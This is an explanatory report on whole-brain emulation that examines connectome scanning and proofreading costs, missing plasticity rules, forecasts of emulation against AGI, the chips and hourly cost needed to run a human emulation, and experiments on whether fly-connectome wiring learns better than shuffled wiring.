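Once the images exist, software has to trace each neuron from image to image. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons into one. At 20 nanometres per image, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images, so even a very rare mistake can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. People then have to find and correct the mistakes, which is called proofreading.

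Tracing neurons automatically has long been the main obstacle. In MIRI's *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects* (2014), Hayworth described the lack of automatic tracing as the one thing holding back the whole field, and called it "ludicrous" to expect significant progress towards human emulation within a decade or two. Proofreaders now need 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron, whose branches are longer and more tangled. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion.

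In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, which may have removed most of that second cost. It starts with fragments of neurons and generates many possible ways to join them. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then rejects the combinations whose branches, curves and proportions don't resemble those of a real cell. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, this let proofreaders work up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

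At that speed, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues use a rate of $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, so it would cost about $74 million. A human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. PATHFINDER therefore makes a mouse map look affordable, but a human one would need software that rarely needs a person's help.

Schons expects that software within years, and says many experts agree. Every human correction can be used to train it, so there is plenty of training data. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on past corrections at Janelia. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains. Both papers still describe human correction as the bottleneck. But AI tends to improve quickly at narrow tasks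 with hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so Schons is probably right.

Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver the genes for 18 proteins into a mouse's brain. Each neuron makes a random combination of these proteins, out of $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, possibilities. Researchers then expand the tissue and stain for the proteins in turn. If an axon disappears into a damaged section and comes out on the other side, its barcode shows which cell it belongs to. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with single-colour staining.

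Barcoding has not yet worked across a whole brain. The best viruses for injection into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells. The cells must also be alive to make the proteins, so barcoding a human brain would mean giving someone gene therapy throughout the brain before they died. Barcodes therefore look more promising for mice than for people.

### The rules that a scan leaves out

Even a perfect scan leaves out most of the rule that Sandberg and Bostrom call $f$. It helps to split this rule into a fast part and a slow part:

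$$\frac{dv}{dt} = F(v, w, I), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = G(v, w, m)$$

Here $v$ stands for the neurons' voltages, $w$ for the strengths and positions of their synapses, $I$ for input from the senses, and $m$ for the chemical state of the brain, including hormones and signals such as dopamine. $F$ describes the neurons' immediate responses and $G$ describes plasticity. A scan gives an estimate of $w$ at the moment of death.

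Researchers understand the physics behind $F$ fairly well, and can measure it in single neurons with electrodes. But they also want to record the activity of a whole brain, to set the model's many unknown values and to check the result. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover only about half of the neurons when the animal is held still. They cover less than a third when it crawls, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and no software can track it fast enough.

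Recording activity is harder in larger brains because light scatters in tissue, and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recording in mice covers about a million neurons, sampled twice a second. Schons assumes that catching every spike in a human brain would require 200 samples a second from each of 86 billion neurons, or about 17 trillion readings a second. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain at this resolution will never be possible.

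They propose to get around this by learning the link between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then using the shape and proteins of neurons in larger brains to predict how those neurons behave. Harvard, Janelia and Google have started doing this with a young zebrafish. They recorded about 70,000 of its neurons during various tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls the general approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored", and a rule learned from fish may not carry over to people.

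Plasticity is harder still. Modellers do have candidates for $G$. The best known depends on the gap $\Delta t$ between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+ \, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if the sender fires first } (\Delta t > 0) \\ -A_- \, e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if the receiver fires first } (\Delta t < 0) \end{cases}$$

The constants $A$ set how much the synapse changes, and the constants $\tau$, usually tens of milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must be. This rule fits many laboratory experiments with pairs of spikes but fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts. It also has no term for $m$, although sleep, stress and drugs all affect what a brain remembers.

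To find a better rule, researchers want to know the strength of a synapse before and after some experience, together with the activity and chemistry in between. High-resolution scans cannot provide this because electron and expansion microscopy both require dead tissue, so they can measure each synapse only once. Scanning a second animal later does not help much, because its synapses were different to begin with. Researchers can watch a few synapses in living tissue with light microscopes, but Zanichelli and colleagues judge that the field still largely cannot track such changes reliably.

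One alternative is to grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, preserve them after different delays and compare the groups. A rough 2026 estimate puts the cost of a million such experiments at about $100 million and of a hundred million at $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of experiments is closer to what is needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they would in a brain. Finding the rules could therefore cost much less than scanning a human brain or considerably more, but without them the emulation would be frozen.

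### Why the estimates differ so much

Cost estimates for a human brain range from $4 billion to well over $100 billion, mostly because they include different expenses and are based on different technologies. The table includes a figure from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page companion to Zanichelli and colleagues' report.

| Source | Target | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Emulation of a brain with under a million neurons | About $100 million | 2029–2034 |
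| Schons | Emulation of a mouse brain | About $1 billion, perhaps ten times more | 2030s, perhaps ten years later |
| Schons | Emulation of a human brain | Tens of billions, perhaps ten times more | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
| Schons | First human connectome, at current equipment prices | About $100 billion | None given |
| 2026 estimate from microscope speeds | Optimised human scan | About $4 billion | None given |
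| *State of Brain Emulation 2025* | International project for human emulation | Over $10 billion | "In about a decade or more" |

Oddly, Schons's estimate for an entire human emulation is lower than his estimate for the connectome alone. The connectome figure is a simple extrapolation from a first mouse costing a few hundred million dollars. He assumes that tracing no longer needs people and multiplies by about 1,000, using current prices for microscopes and storage. The emulation figure is explicitly optimistic and is for some twenty years from now, so it makes sense only if those prices fall a lot. The $4 billion scan is an example of how they might fall, but it covers little beyond the microscopes.

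The last row is also less bold than it looks, because its date appears in a list of projects that funders could support and seems to be when governments might start such an effort rather than finish it.

Schons's mouse estimate assumes that an insect or a small fish has already been emulated, and a human project would need the mouse to work first, so a delay at the first stage would push back every later one. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not reproduce any particular person. He also says a proper emulation must include plasticity, but he gives no separate cost for finding its rules, which is the least predictable part of the project. For that reason, the late 2040s look like an early date rather than a central estimate.

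More funding could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, while AI companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Nobody has offered emulation researchers anything like that amount. It would surely speed up work held back by a shortage of microscopes, but it is less clear how much it would speed up the search for plasticity rules.

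### Forecasts of which comes first

The most detailed attempt at a probability forecast is by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model makes many random draws from uncertain inputs and looks at the spread of results. Sandberg assumed that emulation has to wait for the slowest of three things:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

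In each run, the model sampled a level of detail, usually around that of electrical models of neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then extended past trends in computer prices, assuming an eventual slowdown, to estimate when that budget would buy enough computing power. Serious work on scanning began at a random point in the following 30 years and took about 10 years, give or take 10. The time needed for neuroscience varied much more, with a spread of 30 years.

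Across 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. In about a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough for emulation, and these figures leave those runs out. Later writers sometimes give the model's median as 2059, which comes from an appendix in which Sandberg reran the model with an older set of computer prices.

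Sandberg warned that the results mostly reflected his own guesses, and some of those are now out of date. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of his runs, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025* argues that the main barrier is now a shortage of good experimental data. A billion-dollar limit on computing also looks low for a project that might cost tens of billions in total. Both points suggest that hardware will delay emulation less than Sandberg assumed. But the date then depends on neuroscience, which he considered the hardest part to predict, and a decade looks short for scanning. The 2064 date is therefore a rough estimate, but it is a reasonable reminder that the late 2040s are optimistic.

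*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a more recent survey, offers indirect evidence. It asked 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance that the first such system would come from machine learning and only a 15% chance that it would be a brain simulation. Yet respondents thought brain simulations more likely than machine learning systems to be capable of experience in principle, so the 15% figure must mostly reflect doubts about when, or whether, anyone will build one. Several wrote that emulation would probably come in the distant future or after AGI. The sample was small and probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously, but that bias would not obviously lead them to underrate emulation.

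The economist Robin Hanson, who encouraged Sandberg to build his model, has defended the opposite view, arguing in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* that emulations would probably come before human-level AI of the ordinary kind. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, the rest would take centuries, while he thought emulation might take only about a century. His argument was reasonable if AI progress continued at the same pace, but it has since sped up.

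Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Some heads of AI companies expected it within one to four years. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but it dates from 2023, and its median was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Part of the disagreement comes from how the milestone is defined, since the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the full automation of human labour in 2116.

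So the slowest of these AGI forecasts falls at about the same time as Schons's optimistic date for emulation. For emulation to come first, AI would have to progress more slowly than most forecasters expect, and emulation research would have to go almost perfectly. That is unlikely as of December 2026, because general-purpose AI already does professional-level work in programming and mathematics, while nobody has emulated even a worm. An unexpected halt in AI progress or a lasting international ban on advanced AI could still change the order. Otherwise, the main uncertainty is how much earlier AGI will arrive.

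### Could advanced AI build the emulation?

If AGI comes first, Schons's dates may no longer apply, because they are based on people doing most of the work. PATHFINDER shows that AI can already help with tracing. More capable systems could also design microscopes, choose the most informative experiments and fit models to the results.

Schons doubts that this would speed up the whole project much. Brain mapping has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling wet tissue, at speeds set by chemistry and physics. A typical expansion protocol takes four or five days from preserving the tissue to imaging it, no matter how capable the person or machine running it. Much of the necessary skill comes from years of practice at the bench, and someone has to approve the money for equipment. If a fraction $s$ of the project's time goes on steps that AI cannot shorten, AI can make the project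 at most $1/s$ times faster. If that fraction is a quarter, a twenty-year project would still take at least five years.

That limit is looser than it seems, because many slow steps can run in parallel. With twelve times as many microscopes and robots, a scan that takes a year would take a month. The remaining delay comes from steps that must happen in order. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study plasticity. The resulting plasticity rules then have to work in an emulated mouse before it makes sense to scan a person, because the scan destroys the brain and the team can't go back to stain for an important protein it missed. Each round of testing on mice might take two months. The final scan needs several weeks for its chemistry alone.

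One 2026 estimate is that these steps would take about six months in total after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That assumes about $10 billion of equipment and success at every first attempt, and the same estimate gives a year or more as more realistic. This does not really contradict Schons, who was thinking of AI as a helper in laboratories much like today's, with human staff and ordinary budgets. Both accounts treat physical work as the limit, but the 2026 estimate assumes that a superintelligence could organise that work on an industrial scale almost immediately, which is a lot to assume about factories, supply chains and permission to experiment on human brains.

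Learning would probably be the slowest thing to check. To find out whether an emulated mouse forms and loses memories over three months as a real mouse does, researchers would have to watch a real mouse for three months, even if a fast enough computer could run the emulation in less time.

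## How capable and how costly would a running human emulation be?

A faithful emulation of a human brain would have a person's abilities as soon as it started running. But on 2026 hardware, a moderately detailed one would probably need tens of thousands of AI chips, cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 an hour, and think at about human speed or a few times faster. Ordinary AI already does a lot of professional work thousands of times more cheaply. Emulations could still become affordable if hardware keeps improving for another twenty years, or if they need much less detail than most brain models include.

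These figures take for granted the scan and the rules, which nobody has yet.

### The case for a leap

An AI model can be excellent at mathematics and still fail at something a child finds easy. An emulation that worked properly would have the full set of human abilities, including learning an unfamiliar job with a few weeks of practice. A copy of a particular expert would also keep the expert's skills. The generic emulation that Schons expects to come first might need an education, but only one copy would have to go through it.

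Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated people, whom he calls "ems". Employers would train one em and then make as many copies as they had work for. They could also copy an em for a single afternoon's task and then shut the copy down. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and a typical em to run about 1,000 times faster than a human. He thinks the economy might then double every month or so. Competition between copies would push wages down to about the cost of the hardware needed to run an em.

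Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes minds that are faster than ours, groups of minds that achieve more together than any existing group, and minds that are better in quality than ours. Emulations could become faster than us by running on faster hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Large numbers of copies could form a group that achieves more than any existing one. Improving the quality of a mind would require changing the emulation, for instance by adding neurons or adjusting how strongly synapses change during learning.

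Hanson is more sceptical about modifying emulations. People may be able to copy a brain without understanding it well enough to improve it, so he expects only small adjustments in the early years. Researchers could still try thousands of changes, keep the good ones and restore a backup after the bad ones. But they would have to run each altered copy long enough to tell whether it had become cleverer or just strange, which could be expensive.

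### From synapses to chips

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "moderately complex" model that makes a reasonable starting point. Each neuron has five compartments with separate voltages, and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. The model has no long-term plasticity, so it is a frozen emulation. It advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second of brain time.

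Updating one synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations per step, or 80,000 a second. A neuron takes about 3.45 million a second, but there are far fewer neurons. For the whole brain:

$$\underbrace{1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 80{,}000}_{\text{synapses}} + \underbrace{8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 3.45 \times 10^{6}}_{\text{neurons}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Synapses account for 98% of the total.

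Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 67 trillion of these operations a second (67 teraFLOP/s), so the emulation would need about 209,000 of these chips. The H100's advertised speed for AI is about fifteen times higher, but that speed comes from circuits that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. The brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for these circuits to help much. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a human emulation is within reach of clusters like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s they credit with over 100 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is $10^{18}$ FLOP/s). At 67 teraFLOP/s each, those chips would provide 6.7 exaFLOP/s for a brain simulation, about half of what this model needs.

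Even 209,000 chips would be too few, because a chip also has to fetch each synapse's data before updating the synapse. At 16 bytes per synapse and 10,000 steps a second, the chips would have to read 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so the emulation could need 9 million chips, which would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

Fortunately, most of this work is unnecessary. If a typical neuron fires about once a second, then in almost all of the 10,000 steps nothing arrives at a given synapse, and the computer merely calculates how the effects of the last spike fade. There is an exact formula for that:

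$$x(t + \Delta t) = x_\infty + \big(x(t) - x_\infty\big)\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Here $x$ is some property of the synapse, $x_\infty$ is its resting value and $\tau$ sets how fast it returns there. In event-driven simulation, the program skips the synapse until the next spike arrives, then calculates its current value directly. Each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second all the synapses together need only $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s. The neurons' voltages change continuously, and simulating them still takes $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. The total falls about 44-fold, to the equivalent of 4,800 chips.

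Real savings would be smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that tracking spikes adds overhead when many neurons fire at once. Simulating long-term plasticity would also add computation. Perhaps 10,000 chips would be enough for the arithmetic.

### Memory becomes the limit

Updating synapses less often does not reduce the amount of data the computer must store. For each synapse, it has to record the target neuron, the strength, the short-term state and, if the emulation is to learn, some recent activity. That takes roughly 20 bytes per synapse even with low-precision numbers, or about 3.5 petabytes in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need about 44,000 chips just to hold its synapses.

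One 2026 estimate lowers the requirement to 20,000 chips, or even 10,000, by deleting the weakest synapses. This may be harmless because many synapses are very weak, but nobody has tested it on a detailed brain model, and learning might later have strengthened some of the deleted synapses. For an emulation meant to be faithful, 44,000 chips is the safer estimate.

Existing software gives a similar figure. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) placed 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte chip in their main test. At that density, simulating a human brain would take about 67,000 chips.

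The largest simulation so far avoided most of this storage with a method that an emulation could not use. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran 86 billion simple neurons with 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as the Fudan model, on a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine. Instead of storing a neuron's connections, the program can generate them from a random seed whenever the neuron fires. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. Generating connections this way works because the model's individual connections are random and never change. An emulation's synapses would be copied from a real brain and change as it learned, so the computer would have to store them all.

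The same simulation sustained 24 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used, which shows that arithmetic is only a small part of the difficulty.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has enough memory for one emulation. It has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and does 1.74 exaFLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million. Newer AI chips also help, mostly because they have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes, though each costs more to rent than an H100.

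### How fast could it think?

To run an emulation at $N$ times human speed, the computer has to finish each 0.1-millisecond step in $100/N$ microseconds. In the simplest design, all the chips also have to exchange spikes and synchronise before any of them can start the next step.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes 345 operations to update per step, so a chip can update all of its neurons in about 11 microseconds at the H100's higher speed for low-precision numbers.

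| Speed compared with a human | Time for each step | What fits into that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | Neurons, synapses and messages, with time to spare |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | Neurons, plus 9 microseconds for everything else |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | Not even the neurons |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | Roughly one message between neighbouring machines |
| 1,000× (Hanson's typical em) | 0.1 microseconds | Light travels 30 metres |

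So an emulation on 20,000 chips could run at about five times human speed at most. This limit applies to one particular design, and there are two ways around it. Adding chips gives each one fewer neurons to update, so spending more on chips can add some speed. The chips also don't need to synchronise at every step, because spikes take time to travel through the brain, about 76 steps on average in Feng and colleagues' model. Their software uses this delay to send spikes while the processors are still calculating. A better design might therefore reach tens of times human speed, but a thousand times would take very different hardware.

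Current software is much slower than the table suggests. Golosio and colleagues simulated part of a macaque monkey's cortex with 4.1 million simple neurons, about as many as each of the 20,000 chips would have to handle. Their simulation used 32 older chips and ran 15 times slower than real time. They say the main bottleneck in such simulations is sending spikes between machines, and Schons gives the same explanation for the slowness of the Fudan model. Five times human speed is best read as an upper limit for very well-optimised software.

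### How much would less detail save?

Everything so far assumes a moderately detailed model. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. At the upper end, the emulation would need more chips than anyone could realistically build.

The best-known low estimate, from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), covers the computing power sufficient to perform the brain's tasks by any method, not specifically by emulating a brain. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, and gave a probability of less than 10% that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is required.

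The main argument in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) starts from the number of spikes that arrive at synapses. If the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, then $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spikes arrive every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per spike gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gets the same range for working out whether each neuron fires, by allowing 100 to 1 million FLOP/s for each of $10^{11}$ neurons. He then argues that learning and other kinds of signalling probably add little, mostly because they are slower. That seems plausible for the amount of arithmetic, though learning may still need a lot of memory.

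Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec had assumed that the retina mainly detects edges and motion, which implies $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ operations a second for the whole brain. The artificial neural networks that best predict the retina's output imply $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$. This method gives only a weak estimate, because the retina does more than Moravec assumed and the networks may use far more arithmetic than necessary.

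| Assumption | FLOP/s | H100s for the arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | $10^{15}$ | 15 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | $10^{17}$ | 1,500 |
| Moderate model, synapses updated when spikes arrive | $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 4,800 |
| Moderate model, everything updated at every step | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 209,000 |
| Level that Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough | $10^{21}$ | 15 million |

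Fifteen H100s would cost about $35 an hour to rent, much less than a professional's time. But together they have 1.2 terabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of what the synapses need. Carlsmith's estimate deliberately leaves out memory. It suggests that some program, which might look nothing like a brain, could do a person's thinking on a very modest computer, but not that a human emulation could run on fifteen chips. The estimate is therefore at least as encouraging for ordinary AI as for emulation.

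Simpler neurons would not solve the memory problem either. Schons estimates that even a human simulation with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 chips and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, because it would still have all the synapses.

### What would an hour of its work cost?

At $2 per chip per hour, a common assumption in early 2026, an emulation on 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour, but prices have since gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price on one-year rental contracts rose from $1.70 per chip in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Renting without a long contract usually costs more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* gives a median of about $3.39, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97.

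| Chips | Cost per hour at $2.35 | Cost per hour at $3.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (most synapses deleted) | $23,500 | $33,900 |
| 20,000 (some synapses deleted) | $47,000 | $67,800 |
| 44,000 (all synapses kept) | $103,400 | $149,200 |

A customer who wanted 20,000 chips for years could probably negotiate a discount, or buy the computer. El Capitan's likely price, spread over five years, comes to about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff. This is much cheaper than renting, but still expensive for one worker.

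A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. At $47,000 an hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost 235 times as much for the same work. If it ran five times faster at the same hourly cost, each hour of its thinking would cost $9,400, or 47 times as much. Running it continuously for a year would cost about $410 million. If the emulation were generic and needed a twenty-year upbringing, raising it would take four years at five times human speed and cost about $1.6 billion. Copying the emulation afterward could spread that expense, but each copy would still need its own 20,000 chips.

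The comparison with AI is worse for the emulation. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy, or 200 copies of one that needs 100. Suppose a 2,000-word report takes a person two hours, and an AI model produces 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and drafts to write it. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a typical range for leading models in 2026, the AI's report would cost $1 to $3. The emulation's report would cost about $19,000 at five times human speed and $94,000 at normal speed.

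This comparison is fair only for work that AI does about as well as people, but by late 2026 that includes much programming, mathematics and writing. For everything else, an employer could still hire a person for $200 an hour. An emulation would be worth its price only for a job that needed a human mind but that living people could not do, such as one that needed hundreds of workers with identical training. Some people also hope to use emulations as trusted workers during the development of advanced AI, which is a separate argument.

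Hanson's economy of copies is therefore out of reach on present hardware. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, projected that the world would have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Even if those chips did nothing else, they could run only about 2,000 emulations.

But nobody expects a human emulation in 2026, and hardware can change a lot in twenty years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan has 540 times as much memory as Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004. If the cost of running an emulation fell by the same factor over the next twenty years, it would drop from $47,000 an hour to $87, less than half the professional's rate. That is probably optimistic, since memory has been getting cheaper more slowly than it used to. Still, emulations in the late 2040s could plausibly cost less than people. Processing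 power grew far more than memory between the two machines, by a factor of about 42,000. Ordinary AI can use extra processing power much better than an emulation can, so it would probably stay cheaper than emulations.

### Could engineers compress an emulation?

AI companies often train a small neural network to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Engineers might do the same with an emulation. They could run the full version for a while, record the signals entering and leaving each brain region, and train a smaller network to replace that region. This could greatly reduce the computation needed, judging by the gap between $10^{15}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP/s.

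Distillation should work best for behaviour over a few seconds, because a short run of the emulation gives plenty of examples. Changes in a person's memories and opinions over months would be much harder to capture, because the full emulation would have to live through those months to provide examples. One year of experience would cost about $80 million at five times human speed. Training would also be slow if engineers could use only what the emulation said and did, which carries far less information than its internal signals.

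Replacing a biological model with a neural network does not necessarily reduce the computation needed. Carlsmith notes that deep networks trained to imitate a detailed model of one neuron could imply about $10^{21}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain, some 70 times more than running the moderate model at every step.

If distillation did work, the result might be only a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, not an emulation. It would then be an ordinary AI system with unusual training data, and would have to compete with AI trained on cheaper data.

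### Brain-like chips

Neuromorphic chips look like a more natural fit, since much of their design comes from the brain. They keep memory close to many small processors and do most of their work only when spikes arrive, so they use less time and energy moving data.

Intel's Loihi 2 is one of the best-known neuromorphic chips. Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, combines 1,152 of them to run 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but holding 170 trillion synapses would take roughly 1,330. Each system draws up to 2.6 kilowatts, so 1,330 of them would use up to about 3.5 megawatts, compared with about 31 megawatts for 44,000 H100s. That is a useful saving, but the brain needs only 20 watts. Loihi 2's usual neurons and synapses are also simpler than the ones in the moderate model.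 Zanichelli and colleagues point out that detailed neurons are hard to adapt to event-driven computing because their voltages change continuously.

Engineers in Dresden and Manchester developed SpiNNaker2, which uses large numbers of small general-purpose processors. Researchers can program these with almost any model of neurons or plasticity, which makes the system more suitable for testing emulations. Its largest planned installation, in Dresden, has about 5 million processors to simulate at least 5 billion simple neurons, around 6% of the number in a human brain.

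Speed is the stronger reason to watch these chips. Intel says that Hala Point can run its full billion neurons 20 times faster than a biological brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. If engineers could keep that speed in a machine with a thousand times as many synapses, emulations much faster than people would be a realistic prospect. They would first have to fit far more memory onto each chip and link more than a thousand systems without the connections between them limiting the speed.

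## Does a brain's wiring learn better than random wiring?

A brain's wiring sometimes learns better than random wiring, but not reliably. A network with a fly's wiring can learn to add numbers and to steer a simulated body, and in two large comparisons it learned much better than networks with shuffled wiring. In other comparisons, the advantage disappeared when researchers used a fairer control, or the shuffled wiring did better. No network with wiring copied from a brain has yet done anything that ordinary AI could not already do.

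These experiments are the most direct test available of whether copying brain structure helps AI. Researchers take only the pattern of connections from the animal and use ordinary machine learning to fill in the rest, so they don't need an emulation.

### How a connectome becomes a trainable network

Engineers usually choose the layout of an artificial neural network, and training then adjusts the strengths of its connections until the network does a task well. In a connectome-constrained network, the layout comes from a brain map. One model neuron can influence another only if the map shows a synapse between them. Training can make a connection stronger or weaker but cannot add a new one.

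The network also needs an input and an output. Researchers choose some neurons to receive the input, such as the brightness of each part of an image, and read the answer from the activity of others. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, use a typical rule for what happens in between:

$$h(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,h(t) + \alpha \tanh\big(u(t) + W h(t)\big)$$

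Here $h$ lists the activity of every neuron, $u$ is the input, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the neurons respond. The function $\tanh$ keeps activity between −1 and 1. $W$ holds the connection strengths, and its entry $W_{ij}$ stays at zero unless neuron $j$ connects to neuron $i$ in the real animal.

The founding example is a model of fly vision that Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues published in 2024. It has 45,669 neurons of 65 types, arranged in a repeating hexagonal grid. The team took the number of synapses between each pair of types from the connectome, but it didn't show how excitable each type is or how strong each synapse is. They set 734 such values by training, sharing them among neurons of the same type. They trained the model on clips from an animated film to work out how each part of a scene was moving.

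*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the team trained 50 versions of the model and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the activity of real fly neurons. The trained networks reproduced responses biologists had measured in the fly's motion-detecting neurons. The result is important for neuroscience because it suggests that wiring plus a suitable task can reveal a lot about what neurons do. But it isn't evidence that a fly's wiring learns to see better than other wiring. A good score on the task also didn't guarantee the right mechanism. Two groups of the trained models had nearly the same error (5.297 and 5.316), but one type of motion-detecting neuron preferred opposite directions in the two groups.

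### Why the choice of control matters

To test whether a brain's wiring learns better, researchers need a second network with different wiring and everything else the same. The easiest way to make one is to connect random pairs of neurons, keeping the number of connections the same. This is a weak control, because real brains have hubs, neurons with far more connections than most, and random placement removes them. If the real wiring learns better, its hubs alone might be the reason.

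A degree-preserving shuffle rewires a connectome but keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections, so the hubs, which have the most connections, remain hubs. Suppose neuron A connects to B, and C connects to D. The shuffle swaps the targets, so that A connects to D and C connects to B. A and C still have one outgoing connection each, and B and D still have one incoming connection each. Repeating these swaps millions of times scrambles the whole connectome.

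*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, April 2026) found that the starting values matter too. Dhiman trained the fly vision model to report the direction of a moving edge. In the first comparison, the real and random networks both started from values that earlier training had adapted to the real wiring. After five training steps, the real network's error was 0.514 and the random network's was 0.698. When both started from the same random values instead, the random network's error was lower by 0.002. The real network was still slightly less active, which could save energy, but that difference also disappeared when it was compared with a degree-preserving shuffle.

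So the early advantage came from a head start and a weak control. However, the study is only weak evidence that wiring makes no difference to learning. Dhiman stopped after 5 and 10 training steps, whereas the original model was trained for about 250,000. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, a network that always outputs zero would also get an error of 0.5, so neither network had learned much. The shuffle also made only 0.17 swaps per connection, which left at least two-thirds of the connections where they were.

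### Two clear wins for the fly

Cho and colleagues ran a much longer test and shuffled the wiring more thoroughly. They used MaleCNS, the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and gave each of its 25.6 million connections one adjustable strength. All strengths started at random, so the network kept only the fly's pattern of connections between neurons.

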